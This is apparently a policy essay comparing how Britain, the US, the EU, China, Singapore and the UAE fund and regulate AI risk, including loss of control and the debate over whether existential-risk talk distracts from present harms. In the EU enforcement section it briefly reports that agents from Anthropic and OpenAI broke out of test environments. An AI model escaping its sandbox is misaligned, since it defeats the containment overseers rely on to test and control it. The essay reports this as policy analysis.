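Ministers found it easier to agree on spending than on law. Three weeks before the Budget, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to settle how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. A spending package doesn't force that choice, because it can include some money for every risk, but a statute has to define what it regulates, and the companies it binds will object.

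The nearest thing to a legislative route is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and also covers data centres and IT suppliers. Organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October the Cabinet Office said it would explore changes to the bill and the wider regime to deal with loss of control. Amending the bill would be quicker than starting a new one. But its main duties fall on the organisations that an escaped AI system might damage, so unless ministers widen it substantially, it will do little to restrain the companies that build such systems.

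Andy Burnham has since gone further in his public statements. On 30 November, the day his office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) about growing risks, he called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, but neither step binds companies.

### The American testing centre

The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden and was renamed in June 2025 under President Donald Trump. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reports that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to carry out the tasks assigned to it in the administration's AI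 Action Plan.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls CAISI's funding "precarious" and puts its budget at roughly a tenth of AISI's. On the latest figures the gap is a bit smaller, as AISI's £66 million for 2025-26 (about $86 million) is nearly six times CAISI's $15 million. The ratio would be close to nine if AISI's budget rises to £100 million. The American economy is nearly eight times the size of Britain's, so relative to GDP Britain spends around forty times as much on its testing institute.

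CAISI's budget also limits how many specialists it can hire. If it spent the whole budget on specialists at $300,000 each, including overheads, it could employ 50 and would have nothing left for computing power. AISI has twice that many technical staff. IFP wants Congress to increase CAISI's appropriation and create a foundation that could raise money to bring specialists into NIST's work.

Shulman and Thornley put worthwhile American spending on AI safety and governance at about $1 billion a year, nearly seventy times CAISI's budget. The Energy Department's nuclear laboratories and the Pentagon's research agencies also work on dangerous uses of AI. This work is harder to separate from ordinary defence research, and some of it is secret, so the American total is certainly higher than CAISI's $15 million, but by an unknown amount.

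CAISI's low budget fits the theory that short fiscal horizons discourage investment, because Congress appropriates its money a year at a time. But the theory doesn't explain the whole gap, since Congress has funded much larger scientific agencies the same way for decades. CAISI also lacks a founding statute. A statute would at least make closing it a public decision, and members of both parties have introduced bills in both chambers to provide one.

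### American laws and the White House Accord

Congress has legislated on one present AI harm with almost no opposition. The Take It Down Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, online platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. The harm had identifiable victims, some of them schoolgirls who had campaigned for the law, and the law cost the Treasury very little.

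Funding to address present harms comes mainly through existing agencies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal rule from a general budget of roughly $400 million a year, and the new Threat Disruption Center, which targets scams, draws on two large departments. As in Britain, it is therefore impossible to say what share is spent on AI.

For frontier AI, the federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and he and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) are working to it. "Super Intelligence" is now the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). The companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets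 deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The accord's standards are due four months after the signing, a fraction of the time that a statute and its regulations would take. The accord can move this quickly because it didn't need legislation, but that is also its main weakness. Courts can't enforce its deadlines, and a later president could drop it without a vote. It costs the public almost nothing because the companies pay the auditors.

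Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (from the newsletter Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none has become law.

| Proposal | Main sponsor | How it differs |
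|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Lori Trahan, House | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, Senate | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | One Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. A delay like this is normal for a new regulator, which has to hire staff and write rules, but it matters more here because of the American electoral calendar. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then lapses, so supporters will have to start again. If the new Congress passed the Act by the end of June 2027, which would be very fast, most of it would take effect at the end of December 2028. A new president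 would take office three weeks later, when the regulator would be about as easy to cancel as HS2's northern leg was in 2023.

That calculation assumes that legislators would have to rely on their successors to carry out the law. Legislators could reduce this risk by starting a few measures immediately, such as incident reporting, which needs far less staff than testing. Still, the delay suggests that even the strongest proposal would do little in this presidential term.

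Some states have moved faster than Congress. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, which its law defines as risks of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. California's law covers most of the leading companies because they are based or do business there, but it mainly requires disclosure and doesn't let the state stop a release.

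### The European Union's timetable

The EU has relied more on law than on spending. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, deals with both kinds of risk, but in separate parts that take effect on different dates. The "high-risk" rules are mostly about present harms. They cover systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit, and require data-quality checks and human oversight. Another chapter covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of the most capable ones, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, must assess and reduce "systemic risks".

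In July 2025 experts working for the Commission finished a code of practice that explains how companies can meet this duty. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies in the EU's market therefore have a legal reason to assess loss of control, which the public guide to Britain's risk register leaves out.

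| Date | What starts to apply | Main type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring | Present |
| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | Both |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties | Both |
| December 2027, moved from August 2026 | High-risk rules for areas such as hiring, credit and benefits | Present |
| August 2028, moved from August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | Present |

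The Commission proposed the two postponements in November 2025, arguing that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on the new dates in May 2026. The same deal added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

A simple theory of presentist bias predicts the opposite order. European politicians delayed protection against biased decisions, a harm that people suffer now, and let the rules on catastrophic risk go ahead on schedule, probably because the two sets of rules apply to different businesses. The high-risk rules would bind thousands of European firms, from banks to makers of medical devices, which lobbied for more time, while the systemic-risk rules bind a handful of developers, most of them American. The ban on sexual images moved quickly because the harm was visible and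 very few respectable firms wanted to defend such images.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so these powers apply first to newer models.

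Enforcement has barely begun. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after their agents broke out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the EU's rules will not cover some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development, because a system can escape control before anyone offers it for sale.

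### The EU's money

The Commission created the AI Office in 2024 to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It started with €46.5 million reallocated from existing programmes. By 2025 the office had more than 125 staff, a number similar to AISI's. Comparing the two by headcount overstates how much the EU invests in safety, because the AI Office also promotes AI innovation and coordinates the rest of the Act, while AISI's technical staff work on testing and research.

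A tender that the office issued in 2025 for outside technical help is a better guide to what the EU pays for on catastrophic risk. It offered about €9 million across six subjects, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The figure is a ceiling on future contracts, so it is a promise, like Britain's £120 million. AISI has put more than that €9 million into grants alone.

Long fiscal horizons protect programmes already in the budget but make it harder to fund responses to risks that emerge later. In December 2020, two years before ChatGPT's launch, the EU's governments settled a seven-year budget of about €1.2 trillion for 2021 to 2027. It had no line for an office to supervise general-purpose models, so officials had to cut something else to fund one. Britain's four-year settlement had the same drawback on a smaller scale, but the chancellor could correct it in a single Budget,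 whereas changing the EU's long-term spending limits normally takes the agreement of all 27 governments.

The EU's planning horizon also shrinks as each budget period runs out. In 2021 the EU could plan seven years ahead, but it now has firm budgets for only one more year. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget of almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034, which needs the governments' unanimous agreement and the Parliament's consent. The agreed budget will set spending limits for the whole period. Unless it includes a sizeable reserve, the AI Office could be working well into the 2030s with sums that officials chose based on what AI could do in the mid-2020s.

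## Do governments with little electoral competition invest further ahead?

Democracies do better on average on the available measures of long-term policy, although Singapore also scores well. This mostly runs against the idea that leaders who rarely risk losing an election plan further ahead. China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all have long-term AI plans, but these are mainly plans for growth. None of the three has published a budget tied to catastrophic risk as clearly as the £240 million settlement for Britain's AISI.

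### Olson's stationary bandit

The best-known argument that autocrats can be far-sighted comes from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so his victims have no reason to produce more. A stationary bandit stays and takes a regular cut. He does better if people keep working, so he protects them from other thieves and pays for public goods that raise the income he taxes. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose subjects apparently preferred his heavy taxes to raids by roving gangs.

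How much such a ruler invests depends on his share of the gains. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he will stop spending on public goods once another dollar would add less than three dollars to that income. The country would still gain from more spending, but he would lose. So even a ruler who is certain to stay in power spends less than would be best for the country.

The autocrat's share also affects how far ahead he has to look. If a flood defence costs $1 billion and adds $200 million a year to national income, discounted at 3%, the country as a whole recovers the cost in the sixth year. An autocrat who collects a third of the gain needs just over twenty years. In Olson's simplest example of a democracy, the ruling majority controls the same taxes and also earns a third of national income, so it would recover the cost in the ninth year. The autocrat has to look more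 than twice as far ahead as the majority, and few autocrats can count on two decades in power.

Olson recognized that autocrats may not plan far ahead. A ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing property, repudiating debts and printing money, and so behaves like a roving bandit. Subjects therefore have good reason to wish their king a long life. A known heir also helps, because a ruler who expects his family to succeed him has more reason to care about the distant future. But an autocracy has no independent body to guarantee an orderly succession and no court to hold the ruler to his promises. Olson conceded that elected leaders may have even shorter horizons than the typical autocrat, but he thought secure democracies made up for this with laws and courts that outlast any leader.

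The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that Olson treats the ruler much like a profit-maximising firm, which is a poor description of Stalin or Mao. The economist James Robinson argued in 1998 that the things growth needs, such as the rule of law, threaten a dictator's hold on power. A far-sighted dictator might therefore deliberately hold back development, since a richer middle class may demand a say in government.

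Catastrophic AI risk changes Olson's calculation in one respect. A ruler loses only a third of the income from a neglected road, but he would lose everything, including his power, if an AI system escaped human control. That gives a secure autocrat as much reason as any democracy to fund prevention. But he also wants capable AI for his army, police and tax revenue, and those benefits come sooner.

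### Secure and insecure autocrats

Olson's point about horizons holds up fairly well in comparisons among autocrats. *To invest or insure?* (2008) covers dictatorships in 71 developing countries between 1961 and 2001. Foreign aid was associated with economic growth where dictators had long horizons and with decline where their horizons were short. The proposed explanation is that a threatened dictator spends on repression and on buying off rivals, and puts money aside for himself in case the regime falls.

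*Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) reviews findings that economic growth worsens as autocrats age, perhaps because they have less future to plan for. It also reviews findings that countries with hereditary leaders grow faster, but only where there are few constraints on the leader. Hereditary leaders made up just 6.4% of one large sample.

None of this shows that autocrats as a group look further ahead than elected governments. And the studies measure growth, which a country can achieve while neglecting rare disasters.

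### Chinese officials who move on after four years

A national leader with a long horizon still has to work through officials, whose horizons may be much shorter. China's local Party secretaries and mayors interpret Beijing's broad directives and decide which to prioritize. *Authoritarian Environmentalism Undermined?* (Eaton and Kostka, 2014) covers the careers of 898 municipal Party secretaries appointed between 1993 and 2011. The recommended term was five years, but the average secretary stayed for 3.8, and 23% left within two years. Average tenure fell from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 years between 2002 and 2011. Many secretaries would therefore have left before a five-year plan ended.

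China's central leadership rotates officials to stop them siding with local interests against Beijing. Rotation has benefits, including better coordination. But in 89 interviews, mostly with officials in three provinces, Eaton and Kostka found that it also pushed local leaders towards visible projects that would finish before their next promotion. Complex environmental work, such as moving a coal region into other industries, often got lower priority.

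Statistical studies support this. Using data from 2000 to 2009, *Incentives and Outcomes* reports that city spending tilted strongly towards transport. Transport investment was associated with the GDP growth that helps officials win promotion, while environmental spending visibly reduced pollution but did not improve their chances. Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang (2022) compared officials who faced more and less competition for promotion. Those with better prospects took more rural land for building and produced faster growth in construction and GDP, but invested less in education, public transport and health. According to *Environmental Political Business Cycles*, local leaders also relax pollution rules when doing so helps their careers most.

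This closely resembles the election cycle that Nordhaus described, with superiors in the Party taking the place of voters. China has the advantage that Beijing can change the criteria for promotion, whereas voters decide for themselves what to reward. Its planners did this for the environment by writing binding targets into the five-year plans that began in 2006 and 2011. A binding target needs a number that inspectors can check, such as energy used per unit of output. Nobody has a comparable number for the risk of losing control of an AI system, so a mayor will find it much easier to impress inspectors by building an AI industrial park than by funding safety research.

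### Comparing democracies with autocracies

Millemaci and colleagues asked whether some autocracies grow fast because their leaders care about the population's long-term welfare. They built an index from six expert ratings for more than 100 countries between 1960 and 2019. Three ratings measure whether leaders give reasons for their decisions, appeal to the common good and respect counterarguments. The other three measure whether spending goes to public goods and how equal education and health care are. The researchers averaged the scores over decades and extracted what the six ratings had in common, which accounted for about two-thirds of their variation.

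Democracies scored higher in every decade, by at least 0.85 standard deviations after adjusting for other differences between countries. Nineteen of the twenty highest scorers for 2010 to 2019 were democracies, and the other was Singapore, which ranked twentieth. Nineteen of the twenty lowest scorers were autocracies, and China was in neither group.

Growth, by contrast, varied almost twice as much among autocracies as among democracies, so autocracy is a gamble that sometimes produces very fast growth. If benevolent, far-sighted autocrats explained that growth, some autocracies should also have outscored the democracies on the index. But a larger share of democracies than of autocracies lies above any given score. The researchers conclude that fast growth under autocracy probably comes from the regime's self-interest, as with Olson's stationary bandit.

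The index has an obvious bias towards democracies because it measures whether governments give reasons and respect counterarguments, which is close to what democracy means. A regime could plan decades ahead without doing either. The researchers' main defence is that a country's score tends to rise before its public investment rises as a share of GDP. Most of their results also hold with fewer indicators. To check whether something else was causing both democracy and high scores, they used two very old influences on political systems, irrigation and exposure to the medieval churches, but they warn that these estimates have caveats.

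The Intergenerational Solidarity Index avoids the problem by using mostly national statistics. The scientist Jamie McQuilkin introduced it in *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018), with nine indicators that included low-carbon energy, savings, wealth inequality and primary school class sizes. The philosopher Roman Krznaric's openDemocracy article *To solve the climate crisis, we need more democracy, not less* reports a revised version covering 122 countries. Democracies averaged 60 out of 100 and autocracies 42. Krznaric and McQuilkin divided the solidarity and democracy scales at their midpoints, and classed 75% of democracies and 37% of autocracies as long-term.

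The average hides the cases that matter most for AI. China ranked 25th, ahead of Germany (28th), the UK (45th) and the United States (62nd). Singapore ranked 41st, partly because it generates little renewable energy, so its rank depends heavily on what an index counts. The index's website, *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*, also links high scores to stable government and decentralisation, and notes that wealth might influence both stability and solidarity. China is more decentralised than most autocracies, which may help its score but also gives more power to the local officials with short terms.

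Neither index measures spending on rare catastrophes. A country can score well with good schools and a small carbon footprint yet have no plan for an engineered pandemic. The comparisons give good reason to doubt that autocracy generally lengthens time horizons, but they are weak evidence about AI spending.

### Parties that outlast their leaders

The kind of party in power may predict a government's time horizon better than regime type does. In *A theory of political parties and technological progress*, Simmons (2017) argues that well-institutionalised parties, meaning established organisations whose members span several generations, make governments look further ahead. A 35-year-old member who hopes to be a minister at 55 has a reason to stop today's leaders from ruining the party's future. A party that exists to elect one person has few such members.

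Simmons tested the idea on countries at all levels of economic and political development. The chapter *An empirical investigation of political parties and technological progress* (2017) reports that where institutionalised parties governed, residents received more patents and the country spent a larger share of GDP on research and development. Another chapter of the same book, *The Politics of Technological Progress* (2016), argues that weak parties are more likely to stimulate the economy before elections.

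Gehlbach and Keefer (2007) argue that an autocrat with an institutionalised party can reassure investors, because the party's elite could act together if he tried to seize their assets. Their evidence includes the history of the Chinese Communist Party and comparisons between autocracies.

This could explain why Singapore and China invest heavily in technology while many other autocracies do not. It also means that democracies with strong parties can have the same advantage, if there is one. Within democracies, being likely to win still seems to encourage long-term investment. Jacques's *Electoral competition and the party politics of public investments* finds that the more likely a party is to enter government, the more of its manifesto it gives to long-term investments such as education and technology. This fits Jacobs's view of electoral safety, although his pension cases showed that a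 government with concentrated power may use its safety to push costs onto others.

Research spending and patents lead to growth, which a ruling party can tax and take credit for, while preventing a catastrophe brings it neither revenue nor credit. Simmons's findings would therefore predict generous AI investment in all three of the countries below, but they are a much weaker guide to spending on catastrophic risk.

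### Three long plans for AI

| | Plans run to | Main aim | Catastrophic AI risk | Public budget for that risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2030 | Industrial strength and self-reliance | Covered in a non-binding framework | None published |
| Singapore | 2030 | Research, adoption and a trusted business hub | Covered in a research agreement it hosted | A small safety institute, with other duties too |
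| UAE | 2031 and 2071 | Growth beyond oil | Little in the national plans | None published |

### China

China's leaders face no competitive elections, and the country abolished its presidential term limit in 2018, so their political horizon should be long. However, President Xi Jinping has no public successor, and Olson worried about this kind of uncertainty over succession.

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan set industrial targets for each stage. The core AI industry was to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to more than 1 trillion yuan in 2030. The plan also called for China to have its first AI laws and ethical norms by 2025, along with the ability to assess and control AI's dangers, but the State Council attached no budget to that goal.

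The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, reports in its *China Bulletin* (2026) that the new five-year plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, has the same aims. *Evaluating China's AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (Gruzer, 2026) describes AI and robotics as key drivers of growth in the plan and reports a state-backed venture capital fund of 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) for these and other emerging technologies. The planners intend the fund to run for about twenty years and expect much of the money to come from local governments and private investors. That is far longer than the period AISI's settlement covers, and 0.25% of the fund would exceed that settlement. The government has not said whether any of the fund will go to safety research.

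Before the plan was adopted, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, expected AI to be its recurring theme, linking industry, energy, data and education. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) instead describes the adopted plan's tone on AI as "remarkably subdued". That caution could come from fear of wasted investment as easily as from fear of a catastrophe, so it is weak evidence about spending on AI risks.

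The plan's approach to regulation is mostly to let new industries grow first. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes "sandbox regulation", where firms try out products under supervision, and "trigger-based regulation", where officials generally hold back until a specified problem appears. Waiting for a problem suits delivery robots, whose early failures will be small, but it is a poor way to manage loss of control of AI if the first failure is also the worst.

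Chinese officials have described catastrophic risks in some detail. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024 and revised a year later, covers AI that helps with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as AI that escapes human control. But companies don't have to follow it.

China's binding AI rules are mainly about content. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output within the Party's political limits, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These rules address real harms such as deepfakes, but they also protect the regime, which gives a secure ruler an immediate reason to invest in them. The 2023 rules exempt models that developers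 have not released to the public, so they would not cover a system that escaped during internal testing.

China's legal duties for the most advanced AI systems are light. Zhang Linghan, a professor who advises on Chinese AI law, explained in an interview summarised in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* that developers have no duty to carry out regular red-teaming (attacking a system to find its flaws). The government relies mainly on researchers' ethics and prompt reporting. The revised Cybersecurity Law gained a clause on AI but no new legal requirement, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. New guidelines for AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly.

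China's counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is a network of existing institutes and universities with no published budget of its own. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) call the association's creation a pivotal moment but expect it to face substantial challenges at home.

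Some public money does reach this work. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory has published evaluations of frontier risks, and its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs a new standards group on AI safety. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies have done less. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the safety commitments that leading developers made in Seoul the year before.

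Outsiders can't work out how much China spends on catastrophic risk, because its institutes don't publish budgets broken down that way. Grants are also hard to classify, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A grant for AI *anquan* might pay for research on controlling advanced systems, for cyber defence or for censorship.

Official interest in AI risks is probably growing in China. In March, the country's main planning agency called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI risks, a slightly more specific promise than last year's, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. In July, Xi attended China's largest AI conference for the first time. However, the agency's promise appeared in a work report and is not a budget commitment.

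### Singapore

Singapore holds real elections, but the People's Action Party has won every one since 1959. It took 87 of 97 seats in May 2025. Few governments are as electorally safe, and Singapore's also has the foresight centre that others copy.

Singapore's research budget runs in five-year periods. The government has set aside S$37 billion for all research from 2026 to 2030, and more than S$1 billion for public AI research up to 2030. Priorities for the AI funding include responsible AI, more efficient models and training for researchers. The government has not published a separate figure for catastrophic risk.

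Singapore's first practical steps were testing tools. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, lets companies check their own systems against principles such as fairness and robustness. Project Moonshot followed in 2024 and does the same for large language models. Both are voluntary and mostly test for present harms such as biased or toxic output. They also serve an economic aim, because a small trading country gains if foreign firms see it as a reliable place to build and certify AI.

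Singapore's safety institute is a modest addition to this. In 2024 the government gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which it had set up two years earlier with S$50 million for research on trustworthy technology. The institute studies testing, safe design, AI-generated content and governance. If the S$50 million covers five years, that is S$10 million a year, or a little over 0.001% of GDP. The budget of Britain's AISI is about 0.002% of GDP, and that of the American testing centre is about 0.00005%. Relative to GDP, Singapore's spending is much closer to Britain's than to America's, but only if we count all the centre's work, some of which is unrelated to catastrophic risks.

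Singapore's most direct contribution on catastrophic risk was a meeting that cost very little. In April 2025 it hosted more than 100 researchers and officials, including Americans and Chinese, who agreed on a list of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. The list covers assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of systems after release, including ways to monitor them and shut them down. The Consensus came with no funding, so its effect depends on funders elsewhere. It shows that a government can help with distant risks by bringing people together, without large spending that voters or rivals could attack.

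Singapore has legislated quickly on present harms. An October 2024 law bans realistic fake content that shows election candidates saying or doing things they did not, from the start of the formal campaign period until polls close. Platforms that ignore an order to remove such content face fines of up to S$1 million. The ban first applied at the May 2025 election. The ruling party was secure enough that it had little need to hurry to win votes, but it also had little to lose, since a ban on deepfakes attracts little opposition.

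### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE has the longest stated planning horizon. Its Centennial 2071 plan, launched in 2017, runs to the hundredth anniversary of the country's founding. Hereditary rulers govern the seven emirates, and voters choose only half of an advisory council. The president named his eldest son crown prince of Abu Dhabi in 2023, and Olson thought this kind of settled succession would lead a ruler to plan further ahead.

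The UAE's plans are about prosperity after oil. Centennial 2071 aims for excellent education, a diversified economy and a capable government. The national AI strategy, which runs to 2031, promises up to 335 billion dirhams (about $91 billion) in extra growth. Seven of its eight objectives concern areas such as talent, data, research and the use of AI in industry and public services, and the eighth covers governance and regulation. A 2024 charter added twelve principles, including safety and human oversight, but created no regulator with power over advanced models.

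Olson's theory fits this rather well. The ruling families have a large, lasting stake in the country's income, and they are making an expensive investment that may take decades to pay off. Abu Dhabi set up MGX, an AI investment company, in 2024, and a year later announced a data-centre campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. These projects bring the rulers revenue, influence and American chips, none of which they would get directly from safety research.

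The clearest Emirati work on catastrophic risk comes from G42, an AI company whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. These ties make company policy hard to separate from state policy. G42 signed the Seoul commitments and in 2025 published a framework that sets danger thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. But it has not published what it spends on testing for these dangers, and because it sells AI abroad, it has commercial reasons to reassure its American suppliers.

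Most of the UAE's relevant money is outside the federal budget, in Abu Dhabi's state funds and the companies they own, which don't report spending on AI risk separately. The UAE may be funding work on dangerous AI through its security agencies, and outsiders would have no way to know. The secrecy also removes a check that exists in Britain, where critics can read AISI's yearly budget and ask for more.

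## Does spending on catastrophic risks take money from present harms?

Published budgets like AISI's let critics ask for more money, but also object that the money is going to the wrong dangers. This objection became prominent in June 2023, when the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial, as quoted by Price (2023) in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand and said that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them.

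Attention, money and regulation can move separately, and there is much more evidence about public attention than about money.

### The distraction argument

In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development, citing a risk to humanity. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) noted that the call came just as opposition was growing to data centres and to AI in classrooms. Lennard doesn't claim to know whether the executives are sincere, but argues that talk of extinction is a convenient way to avoid known harms either way, and that the people profiting from AI will probably profit from investment in AI safety too.

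Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds a milder version of this view. In an interview for *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats* (Mills, 2026), he agreed that people should worry about an apocalypse. But he wants governments to work now on how AI will change jobs, and to encourage firms to use it to help workers rather than replace them. He fears that a public debate only about whether AI will kill everyone would leave other issues undiscussed.

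The claim about regulation is the easiest to check, and it fits the evidence badly. The EU postponed its rules on biased decisions and not those on catastrophic risk, but European firms had lobbied for the delay. Britain has legislated on sexual deepfakes but not on frontier AI, which is the opposite of what the claim implies. Lennard's examples are harder to dismiss, since laws on deepfakes do nothing about data centres or military AI.

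### Why an unlikely catastrophe can still deserve attention

Huw Price, a philosopher who helped lead Cambridge's research on existential risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial that, in risk management, the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. To dismiss a risk to the whole species, someone would therefore have to be almost certain that it is negligible. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flying, about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

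The rule is a better guide to whether a risk deserves attention than to how much to spend on it. If the yearly chance of losing Britain's whole population were one in ten million, removing a tenth of that risk would be worth only about £1.4 million a year, enough for a small research team. Justifying more spending requires a higher probability, and Price replies that the probabilities AI researchers give are far from tiny. The argument then depends on whether those estimates are reliable.

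Price borrows a contrast from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Testing AI models is like emergency care, because a false alarm has minor consequences. Taking money from a service that already helps fraud victims is closer to a criminal trial, because a mistake would hurt identifiable people.

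Price wants one community to handle both catastrophic risks and present harms instead of trading one off against the other, partly because specialists who work separately waste scarce money. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that policymakers should give most of their time to urgent risks but should also understand the existential threat.

### Does talk of extinction reduce concern about present harms?

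Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about attention directly. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people:

| Study | Respondents |
|---|---|
| February | 3,000 Americans |
| May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| June | 4,800 Americans |

Each respondent was randomly assigned to read nothing or to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in tone. Respondents then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

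The existential headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. Belief that AI could cause those harms rose by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

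One result did point towards distraction. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after the correction (p = 0.051). The effect disappeared in the third study, which was larger and asked each respondent to rate every statement. Only the second study had British respondents, so the third did not test whether the effect would recur in Britain.

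In the third study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones whatever they had read. Mollick's fear that doom will crowd out everything else therefore looks exaggerated for ordinary readers, at least in the short run. Reading five headlines is much weaker exposure than years of news coverage, though. The main results also come from separate ratings, so people could worry more about every risk at once, while a minister dividing a fixed budget can't spend more on every risk.

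The experiments measured public concern, not spending. The review article *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

### What happened to AISI's work on bias

AISI's change of remit in February 2025 is the best test of whether institutions behave differently from readers. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute, its remit ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

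The AI Safety Institute (2024) did test for bias. It gave a language model invented profiles of teenagers and asked for career advice. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended becoming a diplomat 13% of the time and a historian 74% of the time.

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* now lists six areas of risk research: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Bias is not among them. Ministers were inconsistent about how much had changed. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying the institute's work "won't change", but also announced that the institute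 would not focus on bias. Ten days later Kyle told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team had always focused on (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). Bias was never the institute's main subject, but the career-advice study shows that the institute did research it.

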